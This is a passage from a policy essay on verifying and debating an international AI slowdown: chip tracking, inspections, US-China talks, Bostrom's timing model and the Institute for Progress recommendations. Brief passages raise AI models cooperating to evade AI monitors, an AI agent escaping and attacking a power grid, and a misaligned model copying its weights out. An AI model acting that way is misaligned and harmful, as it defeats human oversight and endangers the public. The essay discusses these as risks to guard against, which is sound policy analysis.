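3. Inspectors confirm that the chips stay where they should be. They can visit, or a chip can prove its approximate location with a secret digital key. If someone extracted the key, they could fake the location.
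4. They check what the chips are doing. They have to confirm that companies describe their jobs accurately, that those jobs follow the rules, and that no large job is missing from the records.
5. Intelligence agencies look for secret data centres.

The fourth step is partly arithmetic. A data centre with 100,000 chips has 72 million chip-hours available in a 30-day month. If its records cover only 70 million, the company has to account for the other 2 million, enough to run almost 2,800 chips all month. Those chips may have been idle, but inspectors would need evidence of that.

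Electricity use can reveal a hidden data centre. A cluster of 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draws about 70 megawatts, not counting cooling and other equipment. The secret Chinese project imagined in Plan A is therefore built under a hydroelectric power station and supplied with smuggled chips. A country could also spread its chips over many smaller sites and train a model across them, so tracing chips from the factory is more promising than searching for suspicious buildings.

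Much of a slowdown could start before the monitoring equipment is ready. Inspectors could visit data centres today and confirm that the chips were cold and switched off, but shutting down the chips would stop companies from serving customers. Kokotajlo prefers devices that would let existing data centres run models but not train them. He estimates that the first equipment would cost less than $10 billion and that monitoring would add 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data centre. A crash programme to get the equipment working would take about 6 to 18 months.

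If governments rejected full transparency, they might use another device that doesn't exist yet. Chinese inspectors would bring their own AI to an American data centre, let it search the private records, and learn only whether the company had broken the rules. Afterwards, they would delete the AI and destroy the device so that no secrets could leave the data centre. American inspectors would do the same in China.

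Algorithms are the hardest part to verify. A researcher can have an important idea without using any chips, and can explain it to someone else in an afternoon. Better algorithms also let a secret project do more with the chips it has. Plan A makes this worse in one way, because a secret project could use everyone's published research. Plan A aims to limit the damage by having companies improve AI mainly with more compute, or with methods that are hard to copy, such as large libraries of training tasks. MIRI's researchers would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer, but such a ban is much harder to enforce than a limit on chips.

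### How much time could imperfect checks gain?

Checks can be useful even if they miss some chips. The Plan A team member thinks a secret project would have about one-thirtieth of the compute that the leading companies had before the deal. How much this would slow the project depends on how strongly compute affects the speed of progress.

Suppose speed is proportional to compute raised to the power k. If k = 1, a project with a thirtieth of the compute takes 30 times as long. If k = 0.5, it takes only about 5.5 times as long:

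| Time a leading company would need | Secret project, k = 1 | Secret project, k = 0.75 | Secret project, k = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 months | 15 years | 6.4 years | 2.7 years |
| 12 months | 30 years | 12.8 years | 5.5 years |
| 24 months | 60 years | 25.6 years | 11 years |

Plan A's more detailed model estimates that a secret project would need more than a decade. Kokotajlo adds that anyone who expects a small secret project to succeed within two years should expect the leading companies to succeed within a few months, and so should worry even more about the current race. This is a good reply to people who use secret projects as an argument against any deal, but it doesn't prove that Plan A would last until 2040.

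The table assumes that the secret project gets no better algorithms from outside. In MacAskill and Moorhouse's conservative case, algorithms become 2.5 times as efficient each year. At that rate, a project with a thirtieth of the chips could within four years do as much as the leading companies could before the deal. A deal that counts chips but lets algorithms improve freely might therefore give only a few years of safety from secret projects.

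The team member still thought there was only about a 10% chance that a secret project would reach expert-level AI undetected before 2040. The chance that the deal would break down or weaken for any reason was 50%, so by the team's own estimates politics is a bigger threat than hidden chips. But even a deal that broke down early would have gained some time. If the risk of breakdown were constant at about 6% a year, the deal would last an average of roughly eight of the 11 years from 2029 to 2040.

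### Would the deal hold?

Tom Davidson's main criticism is that Plan A piles up "dry tinder", meaning extra data centres that could start an extremely fast intelligence explosion if the rules failed and nobody destroyed the chips. Davidson would instead limit chips and let software improve. If that deal collapsed, countries would first have to spend a long time building new data centres.

Kokotajlo calls this a very reasonable alternative, but gives three reasons for preferring his version. People can't uninvent an algorithm the way they can destroy chips. New kinds of AI are also more likely to break existing safety methods than larger versions of familiar ones. And a safe design might need ten times as much compute as an unsafe one, so having more chips would make it more practical. *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* does acknowledge that limits on compute would be easier to enforce.

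The threat to destroy chips may also not be believable, because a country that carried it out would expect to lose its own. Suppose losing its chips would be a tenth as bad for a country as an AI catastrophe. It would then destroy its rival's chips only if it put the chance of catastrophe above 10%. The threat gets weaker as the deal makes everyone richer, because countries have more to lose. If the country's economy came to depend so much on AI that losing its chips would be four-tenths as bad as a catastrophe, the chance would have to be above 40%.

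Kokotajlo wants the threat to be costly to carry out, so that countries won't use it in an argument about tariffs. They would negotiate over smaller disputes. For example, if a Chinese company developed an AI that kept learning while people used it, many existing safety tests might stop working. The United States would see this in the public logs and could demand that China stop it, perhaps threatening new tariffs. This is reasonable, but a country might still press ahead with a project that looks probably safe and isn't. Kokotajlo admits this and says his greatest concern is that regulators will approve something dangerous by mistake. Countries that objected to the project might not be frightened enough to give up their own chips.

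China may not want the deal. Some critics whose views Zvi collects think China might accept equality with the United States in AI, but not a deal that keeps it behind, and Plan A would keep the United States ahead in compute. Kokotajlo thinks Chinese leaders probably don't worry much about losing control of AI and expect to win in the long run. They might want a deal if either belief changed. He guesses that the United States is less likely than China to want one, because the United States is ahead. Zvi expects acceptable terms to be hard to find, but notes that countries have often made agreements that looked impossible until a crisis.

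Another critic, Mitchell Porter, doesn't believe that people could keep control of millions of expert-level AIs for years, however good the monitoring. The authors reply that the law would tightly restrict AI research and that other AIs would watch for attempts to get around it. This might stop a single misaligned model, but it would work less well if many models shared the same flaw or cooperated. Nobody has tested such a system on a scale close to this.

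Under Plan A, each country would regulate its own companies, and the others could only see what was happening. A more common complaint, that the plan would create an all-powerful global regulator, is therefore a misreading. But the arrangement also leaves nobody to settle a dispute between the United States and China.

### What governments have agreed so far

Governments have agreed to much less than Plan A would need. After their summit in September 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping announced a channel for handling AI incidents and a regular dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits, with a meeting planned for November. Wu reports in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) that the summit produced no major breakthroughs and that the Chinese statement was one page long. The White House called the subject "super intelligence", while the Chinese government called it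 AI, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

An incident channel could still prevent a disaster. If an American AI agent escaped and damaged a Chinese power grid, American officials could quickly explain that they hadn't ordered an attack and help stop the agent. But neither government has said what counts as an incident, how the channel will work or which agency will use it, according to VietNamNet's *Mỹ và Trung Quốc thiết lập đường dây nóng*. Trump said AI had taken up little of his time with Xi and that the United States would not share its advances. AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) notes that Xi called for AI to remain under human control.

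Experts who support the talks mostly want to keep them narrow. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, recommend regular meetings modelled on a US–China agreement about military encounters at sea. They argue that such talks last when the subject is limited and both sides get something useful. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, propose that the two countries exchange technical advice and leave out export controls and anything resembling arms control. Narrow talks like these are more likely to last, but they can't slow AI development. They could help with a later deal if the same officials also began to discuss how to count chips.

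Britain is trying to bring in more countries. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants the G20, a group of the world's largest economies, to sign a "Manchester Compact" on AI at its summit on 27–28 November 2027. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists what it would cover:

- People can tell when AI is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks and report incidents quickly.
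- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI benefits the public and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

The UK AI Security Institute will publish proposed technical standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. It told Burnham that, although it was highly uncertain, it believed AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it. It also found no reliable evidence that current safety methods would be adequate for much more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

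| | Plan A | US–China channel | Proposed Manchester Compact |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Limit on capability | A ceiling that both countries raise together | None | None announced |
| Tracking of chips | Nearly all chips | None | None announced |
| Outside checks | Public research logs and inspections | None announced | Independent experts check developers |
| Incident reports | Visible in the public logs | Yes, but with no definition of an incident | Developers report quickly |
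| Response to cheating | Diplomatic pressure, then destruction of new chips | None | None announced |

The compact could help a later slowdown by establishing that outsiders may inspect AI companies. But its timing is a problem because some forecasters expect AI to surpass the best human AI researchers in 2027, possibly before the summit. Burnham has acknowledged that the world can't wait that long to act.

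American support is also doubtful. The Associated Press's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) contrasts Burnham's proposal with Trump's view that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. Britain could still get other countries to adopt common standards, but without the United States those standards wouldn't bind most of the companies that build the strongest models.

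## What is the case against slowing down, and which preparations survive it?

Slowing down AI could waste the American lead over China, delay cures, and give a few companies or officials too much power. For these reasons, a long slowdown by one country alone would probably be a mistake. These objections are much weaker against a short delay, and they barely apply to preparations such as better detection of new viruses, which would be worth paying for even if AI progress turned out to be slow.

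Some opponents of slowing down don't believe the warnings about AI's dangers. President Trump has called them "a hoax", and Nvidia's Jensen Huang thinks they are overblown, according to Garekar's *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (2026). The essay *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* instead considers the objections that remain for someone who thinks people could lose control of superintelligent AI.

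### Losing the lead to China

The Trump administration's main objection is that the first country to build the most powerful AI will dominate the others. "Whoever wins AI, wins," Trump said in September, the day after Dario Amodei called for slower progress. When he signed the White House accord, he added that there would probably be no second place, IANS reported. He also expects winning to help with the technology's risks, according to *US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait* (2026). If he is right, an American slowdown would leave the Chinese government in control of a superintelligence that was no safer, and perhaps built with fewer precautions.

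However, a leading country can slow down and stay ahead if the delay is shorter than its lead. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, puts the US lead at about eight months. The AI Futures Project estimates four to eight months, but thinks a rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped.

Slowing down by cutting capability research also delays progress less than it might seem to, because a company's compute keeps growing. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models a company that puts half its compute into capability research. The company takes 18 months to get from AI that automates software engineering to AI that beats top human experts at virtually everything. If it halved its research share, it would take 22.1 months, only about four months longer. By the same formula, it could cut the share to about 14% before the delay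 reached eight months. The model assumes that compute doubles every six months and that four times as much compute makes research twice as fast.

Other critics doubt that the race has a winner. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, argue that AI development isn't a race and isn't worth running as one. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* points out that AI models are quickly becoming interchangeable. On one popular service, four of the six most-used models in April 2026 were Chinese. This is good evidence about today's market, but it settles little about an intelligence explosion, which could turn a small lead into a very large one.

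China might also want to slow down for its own sake. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026) models two rival countries, each of which prefers to pause if the other does too, once it thinks losing control of AI would be harmful enough. In November 2024, the United States and China reached a narrow agreement not to delegate decisions about nuclear weapons to AI, according to The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal*.

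Racing also doesn't guarantee that the United States keeps its lead. If China stole the weights of the best American model, the lead would disappear immediately. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, argues more generally that national security requires stronger rules for AI, and that countries are wrong to think they become safer by removing safeguards to go faster.

The China objection is therefore strong against the United States alone slowing down for several years, but weak against a delay of a few months, or a longer one if China verifiably does the same.

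### Lives lost to delay

Superintelligence could cure diseases and slow ageing, so a delay could lead to a great many deaths. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, argues this from the standpoint of people alive today. About 170,000 people die every day. Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, where a patient can wait for a more skilful surgeon but may die first.

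In Bostrom's simplest model, people have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence and 1,400 with it. Launching it immediately then gives them more expected years than never launching it, unless the chance that it kills everyone is above 97%. This threshold is little help in judging a short slowdown, because the alternative in the model is to give up superintelligence forever.

Suppose superintelligence would prevent every death from its first day. At 170,000 deaths a day, waiting a year for it would mean 62 million deaths that it could have prevented. The world has about 8.3 billion people, so lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point saves 83 million lives on average. A one-year wait would therefore save more lives than it loses if it lowered the risk by more than about 0.75 percentage points (62 million divided by 8.3 billion). Lowering the risk from 10% to 9%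 would be enough, but lowering it only to 9.5% would not.

No treatment would reach everyone on the first day, and drug trials take years. If superintelligence would prevent only some of that year's deaths, the break-even point is lower:

| Deaths it would have prevented | Lives lost by waiting a year | Break-even cut in extinction risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All | 62 million | 0.75 percentage points |
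| Half | 31 million | 0.37 percentage points |
| A tenth | 6 million | 0.07 percentage points |

If the catastrophe would kill only half of humanity, these break-even points double.

Bostrom also works out the best length of delay when safety research steadily reduces the risk:

t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

Here p is the risk today, r is the rate at which safety research reduces it, and m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after superintelligence. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a fifth each year, the best delay is 3.2 years with Bostrom's death rates.

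But Bostrom sets m₀ at 2.5% a year, which would mean more than 200 million deaths a year, over three times the real number. A constant rate of 2.5% gives the right average of 40 remaining years, but it puts far too many of the deaths in the first few years. With the real rate of 0.75%, the best delay in the same example is about 8.6 years. It would be a little shorter if the model accounted for today's population aging during the wait, but still longer than with Bostrom's own figures.

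Whether a delay is worthwhile then depends on how much it would reduce the risk. In Gan's scenario, the first month of delay lowers the 75% chance of catastrophe by about two percentage points, more than 30 times the cut needed for a month's delay to break even. But the 75% is a pessimistic judgement by the AI Futures Project, and Gan had to assume how productive safety research is. If that research achieved nothing, a delay could raise the risk, because people would live with dangerous models for longer before anyone built a safe one.

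The mathematician Olle Häggström's more basic objection, in *Full speed ahead!*, is that Bostrom leaves out future generations, who would lose everything if humanity went extinct. Most people would also refuse a large risk of death for a chance to live to 1,000, and Häggström thinks a solid majority of the world's population should consent before anyone takes such a gamble. Bostrom replied in a discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that the focus on people alive today is only one part of a plausible moral view, and not necessarily the one to act on.

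A year's delay is worthwhile if it cuts the risk by more than 0.75 percentage points, even if we count only people alive today. Counting future generations makes the case for waiting much stronger. But the costs and benefits of waiting fall on different people, so someone who is 85 or seriously ill has good reason to want superintelligence sooner than a healthy 20-year-old does.

A slowdown in AI research would not necessarily delay every cure. Companies could give more of their compute to scientists who use existing models to look for drugs, which might make some treatments available sooner.

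### Power for companies and governments

Rules written for the largest AI companies may protect them from competition. David Sacks, the former White House adviser, accused Amodei of seeking "regulatory capture" to hold back newer rivals. Sacks also thinks a worried company should slow down on its own, and told Amodei to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission".

Robert O'Callahan, a software engineer who signed "Pacing the Frontier", answers the accusation about motives in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* (2026), saying he believes every signatory he knows is sincere. He may well be right, but sincere people can still write rules that only large companies can afford to follow.

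Sacks's suggestion that a company slow down alone has a different problem. In Gan's model, the company's rivals slow down only partly, so most of the danger remains. Three companies racing at full speed get through the period in 18 months, while a rule binding all three would stretch it to 69 months.

Competition also conflicts with safety. Gan finds that each company races harder when there are more companies. A rule that drove small developers out of business could therefore slow the race but concentrate power in the remaining companies. Exempting developers far from the frontier would avoid much of this conflict, since they add little to the danger.

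Governments could misuse a slowdown too. Bostrom worries that enforcing a pause could require a powerful control apparatus and push the world toward totalitarianism. An exemption for national security could move AI research into the military, where outsiders would see less of it. A short pause could also turn into a permanent ban, because each group of officials would have its own reasons to extend it. Some people who want a way to pace AI share part of this worry. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI signed "Pacing the Frontier" but hopes the new institutions won't become sprawling or excessive, according to The Decoder.

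But going at full speed doesn't prevent power from being concentrated. If one company automated its research and kept its best models for internal use, it could gain an enormous advantage over everyone else, including the government.

Officials already have a good deal of power over AI companies. Congress had passed no law specifically on AI safety, so in June 2026 the White House used export control law to make Anthropic withdraw Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for a couple of weeks. A law with published thresholds, appeals to a court and an expiry date would probably restrain officials more than letting them improvise. Giving a single agency the power to decide who may train a model would still be risky.

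### Compute that piles up during a pause

Tom Davidson's worry about the extra data centres under Plan A also applies to an ordinary pause, because AI might advance explosively once the pause ended. Bostrom thinks such a jump could be riskier than steady progress, because people would have had no chance to get used to the systems in between.

According to Gan's equations, a company that paused for a year at the start of the 18-month period would have four times as much compute when it resumed. If it again put half of that into capability research, it would finish in about 11 months. The year-long pause would then delay the most capable model by only about five months, and the dangerous period would go by much faster.

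Gan (2026) explains in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* that the extra compute could also make the company safer. After waiting a year, the company could follow its original 18-month path with an eighth of its compute and use much of the rest for safety research. In one version of this plan, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 8%. Customers lose 13% of the value of the company's services over five years, but they get no service for the first two years.

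This works only if safety research is productive enough. In Gan's scenario, if safety research is less than 57% as productive as the main estimate assumes, no plan can both cap the monthly risk at about 1% and delay progress by no more than a year.

The objection is therefore right about a pause that ends with no further limits. To avoid a sudden jump, companies would also have to accept limits on how they used their compute afterwards. Those limits would be harder to agree on than the pause itself, since every company would by then have the means to race ahead.

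### What if automated research changes little?

A slowdown would be pointless if automated research only kept AI improving at its current rate. A false alarm would also do lasting harm. Bostrom points out that if people paused too early and nothing happened, they would be less willing to pause when it mattered.

The Institute for Progress reviewed the evidence in August and found only limited signs of a speedup. METR's November assessment of Anthropic weakens this objection but doesn't refute it.

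Governments can deal with this uncertainty by agreeing in advance to slow down only if certain things happen. If progress stays modest, nobody has to slow down, and the only loss is what was spent on preparation. It is hard to choose triggers that go off early enough to help but aren't set off by random jumps in the data.

### What the Institute for Progress proposes

The most detailed plan of this kind is *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026), which the Institute published on 6 August. Fist, Khan and colleagues write in a shorter version, *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, that they aren't certain the benefits of pacing outweigh the downsides. They want the government to prepare anyway, partly because an unprepared government could do something much worse. If a serious accident frightened the public, politicians might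 ban new data centres, which would delay useful applications of AI along with dangerous research.

In the first part of their two-part design for pacing, the government and companies would work out which kinds of automated AI research are likely to be dangerous and set thresholds for them. The Institute for Progress suggests three examples: an AI system that finds an efficient way to break a major encryption system, one that designs a biological weapon people could make cheaply, or a series of misalignment incidents that causes a certain amount of harm.

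If AI crossed a threshold, the government would encourage companies to move staff and compute out of the riskiest research. Companies could shift both to safety research and defences against AI-enabled attacks, or to serving customers and building applications. AI might still improve much faster than it does today.

This is cheaper for companies than a pause, because they could earn money from the compute they moved to customers. But Fist and colleagues don't specify what the encouragement would be. A company that expected automated research to put it permanently ahead would need a very large reward, or the threat of a legal penalty, to give up that advantage.

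They chose their 23 recommendations using five criteria:

- A policy should target only AI development that could cause serious and irreversible harm.
- It should slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible, and preferably speed it up.
- It should cost little or bring clear benefits even if automated research turns out not to be dangerous.
- It shouldn't put careful companies and countries at a systematic disadvantage.
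- It shouldn't create a regulator that someone is likely to misuse.

The recommendations fall into seven areas. The table gives one from each, with an assessment of how useful it would be if AI progressed slowly:

| Area | Recommendation | Useful if progress is slow? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Transparency | Require developers to report incidents and disclose how they manage the risks of automated research | Yes |
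| Government expertise | Give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) at least $84 million a year | Yes |
| Risk management | Have CAISI write guidelines for very rapid progress, including thresholds | A little |
| Verification | Offer prizes to teams that can cheat on a mock agreement without getting caught | Partly |
| Resilience | Spend $80 million a year on a warning system for new pathogens | Yes |
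| The US lead | Stop sales of key chipmaking machines to the whole of China | Disputed |
| International cooperation | Use the US–China dialogue to develop shared guidelines | A little |

### Preparations that help either way

The pathogen warning system is the easiest preparation to defend. It would sequence genetic material from travellers, wastewater and patients to find new diseases early, and it would be useful in a natural pandemic even if nobody used AI to design a virus. It also avoids all the objections to slowing down, because it doesn't restrict AI. The same is true of stockpiling respirators and of using AI to find and repair flaws in widely used software, although attackers can use similar tools to find the flaws first.

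Better defences also make a slowdown less likely to be needed. If hospitals and power grids could withstand attacks by a more capable model, companies could safely develop that model sooner.

Incident reporting is nearly as good. Fist and colleagues point out that neither California's nor New York's law on frontier AI would have required OpenAI to disclose the break-in at Hugging Face. A bill introduced in July, the FRONTIER Act, would require developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, including incidents involving models they use only internally. Even if AI progressed slowly, these reports would help companies avoid repeating each other's mistakes.

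Companies can publish some data without waiting for a law. OpenAI (2026) reports that by mid-August its median researcher, ranked by use of AI agents, used more than $600 worth of model time a day at customer prices. At the 90th percentile, the figure is now more than $7,000. These figures help track automation, but a company can stop publishing them as soon as they become embarrassing.

The extra $84 million a year for CAISI is a small price for a government that understands what companies are building. It would cover about six weeks of Anthropic's safety compute, based on a rough estimate of $14 million a week. A less obvious drawback is the influence CAISI would gain. Under the plan, it would place staff inside companies and sign contracts with them, while also advising on the rules those companies must follow. Its staff could grow too close to the companies, or a president could use the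 agency to punish a company he disliked. CAISI would need some independence from both the companies and the president.

Guidelines for very rapid progress would take little effort to write and could save months in a crisis. They wouldn't slow anyone down until AI crossed a threshold. But the largest developers would advise CAISI on where to set the thresholds, and they have an interest in setting them too high, or in adding requirements that hurt smaller rivals. Smaller companies and outside evaluators should have an equal say, and CAISI should publish its reasons for each threshold.

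Talks with China also require little sacrifice. The Korea Times article compares them to the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, which established common definitions and a forum for comparing data but set no binding limits. Less than two months later, researchers published the discovery of the ozone hole, and in 1987 governments turned the framework into the binding Montreal Protocol. Talks about AI could likewise become the basis for a binding agreement if an accident changed governments' minds. Limiting AI would be harder, though, because countries have much more to gain from it than they did from the chemicals in refrigerators and spray cans.

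### Preparations with hidden costs

Extending the American lead is the most doubtful of the seven areas. The Institute estimates that the United States has about ten times as much AI compute as China. Tighter controls on chips and chipmaking machines could raise that ratio to well over 100 and add several months to the lead. Stopping Chinese companies from training their models on the outputs of American models might add another seven months. In the best case, the lead would grow to more than two years.

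A longer lead would make it easier to slow down without losing to China, but American companies could also use it to go faster, and nothing in the export controls would stop them. A reader of Fist and Khan's *Should we pace AI self-improvement* asked how a plan to shift resources away from ever more capable models could also call for extending the lead in them. Measures to extend the lead would make more sense if companies had to spend part of the extra time on safety.

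The controls could also undermine the talks with China. Sputnik's *US Tug-Of-War to Slow AI Designed to Contain China* (2026) reports that Chinese experts see the American calls to slow down and to race ahead as two ways to hold China back. Sputnik, as Russian state media, has its own reasons to repeat this view. Still, American negotiators would struggle to persuade China that a slowdown was meant to protect everyone while their own government was trying to make China's disadvantage ten times larger.

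The Institute also wants Congress to make it easier to build power plants and data centres. This would help the economy if AI progress was slow, since hospitals, factories and scientists could use the extra computing power. But if progress was fast, the same data centres could make an intelligence explosion more abrupt. The government could reduce that risk by requiring new data centres to have equipment that shows whether they are training models or serving customers. Installing this equipment during construction would be much cheaper than adding it afterwards.

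Protecting model weights from theft is in the same area but has few of these drawbacks. The Institute cites an estimate that a small, highly secure data centre, which could show that the idea works, would cost $37–50 million. Better security would protect the American lead without making anyone's AI more capable, and would make it harder for a misaligned model to copy itself out of the company. It wouldn't require China's agreement, and it would still protect valuable property if AI progress were slow.

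Publishing more of the science behind AI progress is harder to judge. Fist and colleagues want companies to share general findings about what makes models better, so that outsiders can forecast progress. They think leading American and Chinese companies already know most of these findings. If so, publishing them would do the United States little harm, but otherwise it would help Chinese companies catch up, which the export controls are meant to prevent.

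Gan's work on racing suggests that openness could also slow companies down. In the model, if every company immediately published its capability findings, none could get ahead by racing, and all would slow to the pace they would have chosen together. Real companies would publish late and keep their best ideas secret, so the effect would be much weaker. For now it seems wiser to publish measurements of how fast AI is improving and how much research it does, but not the methods that would help others go faster.
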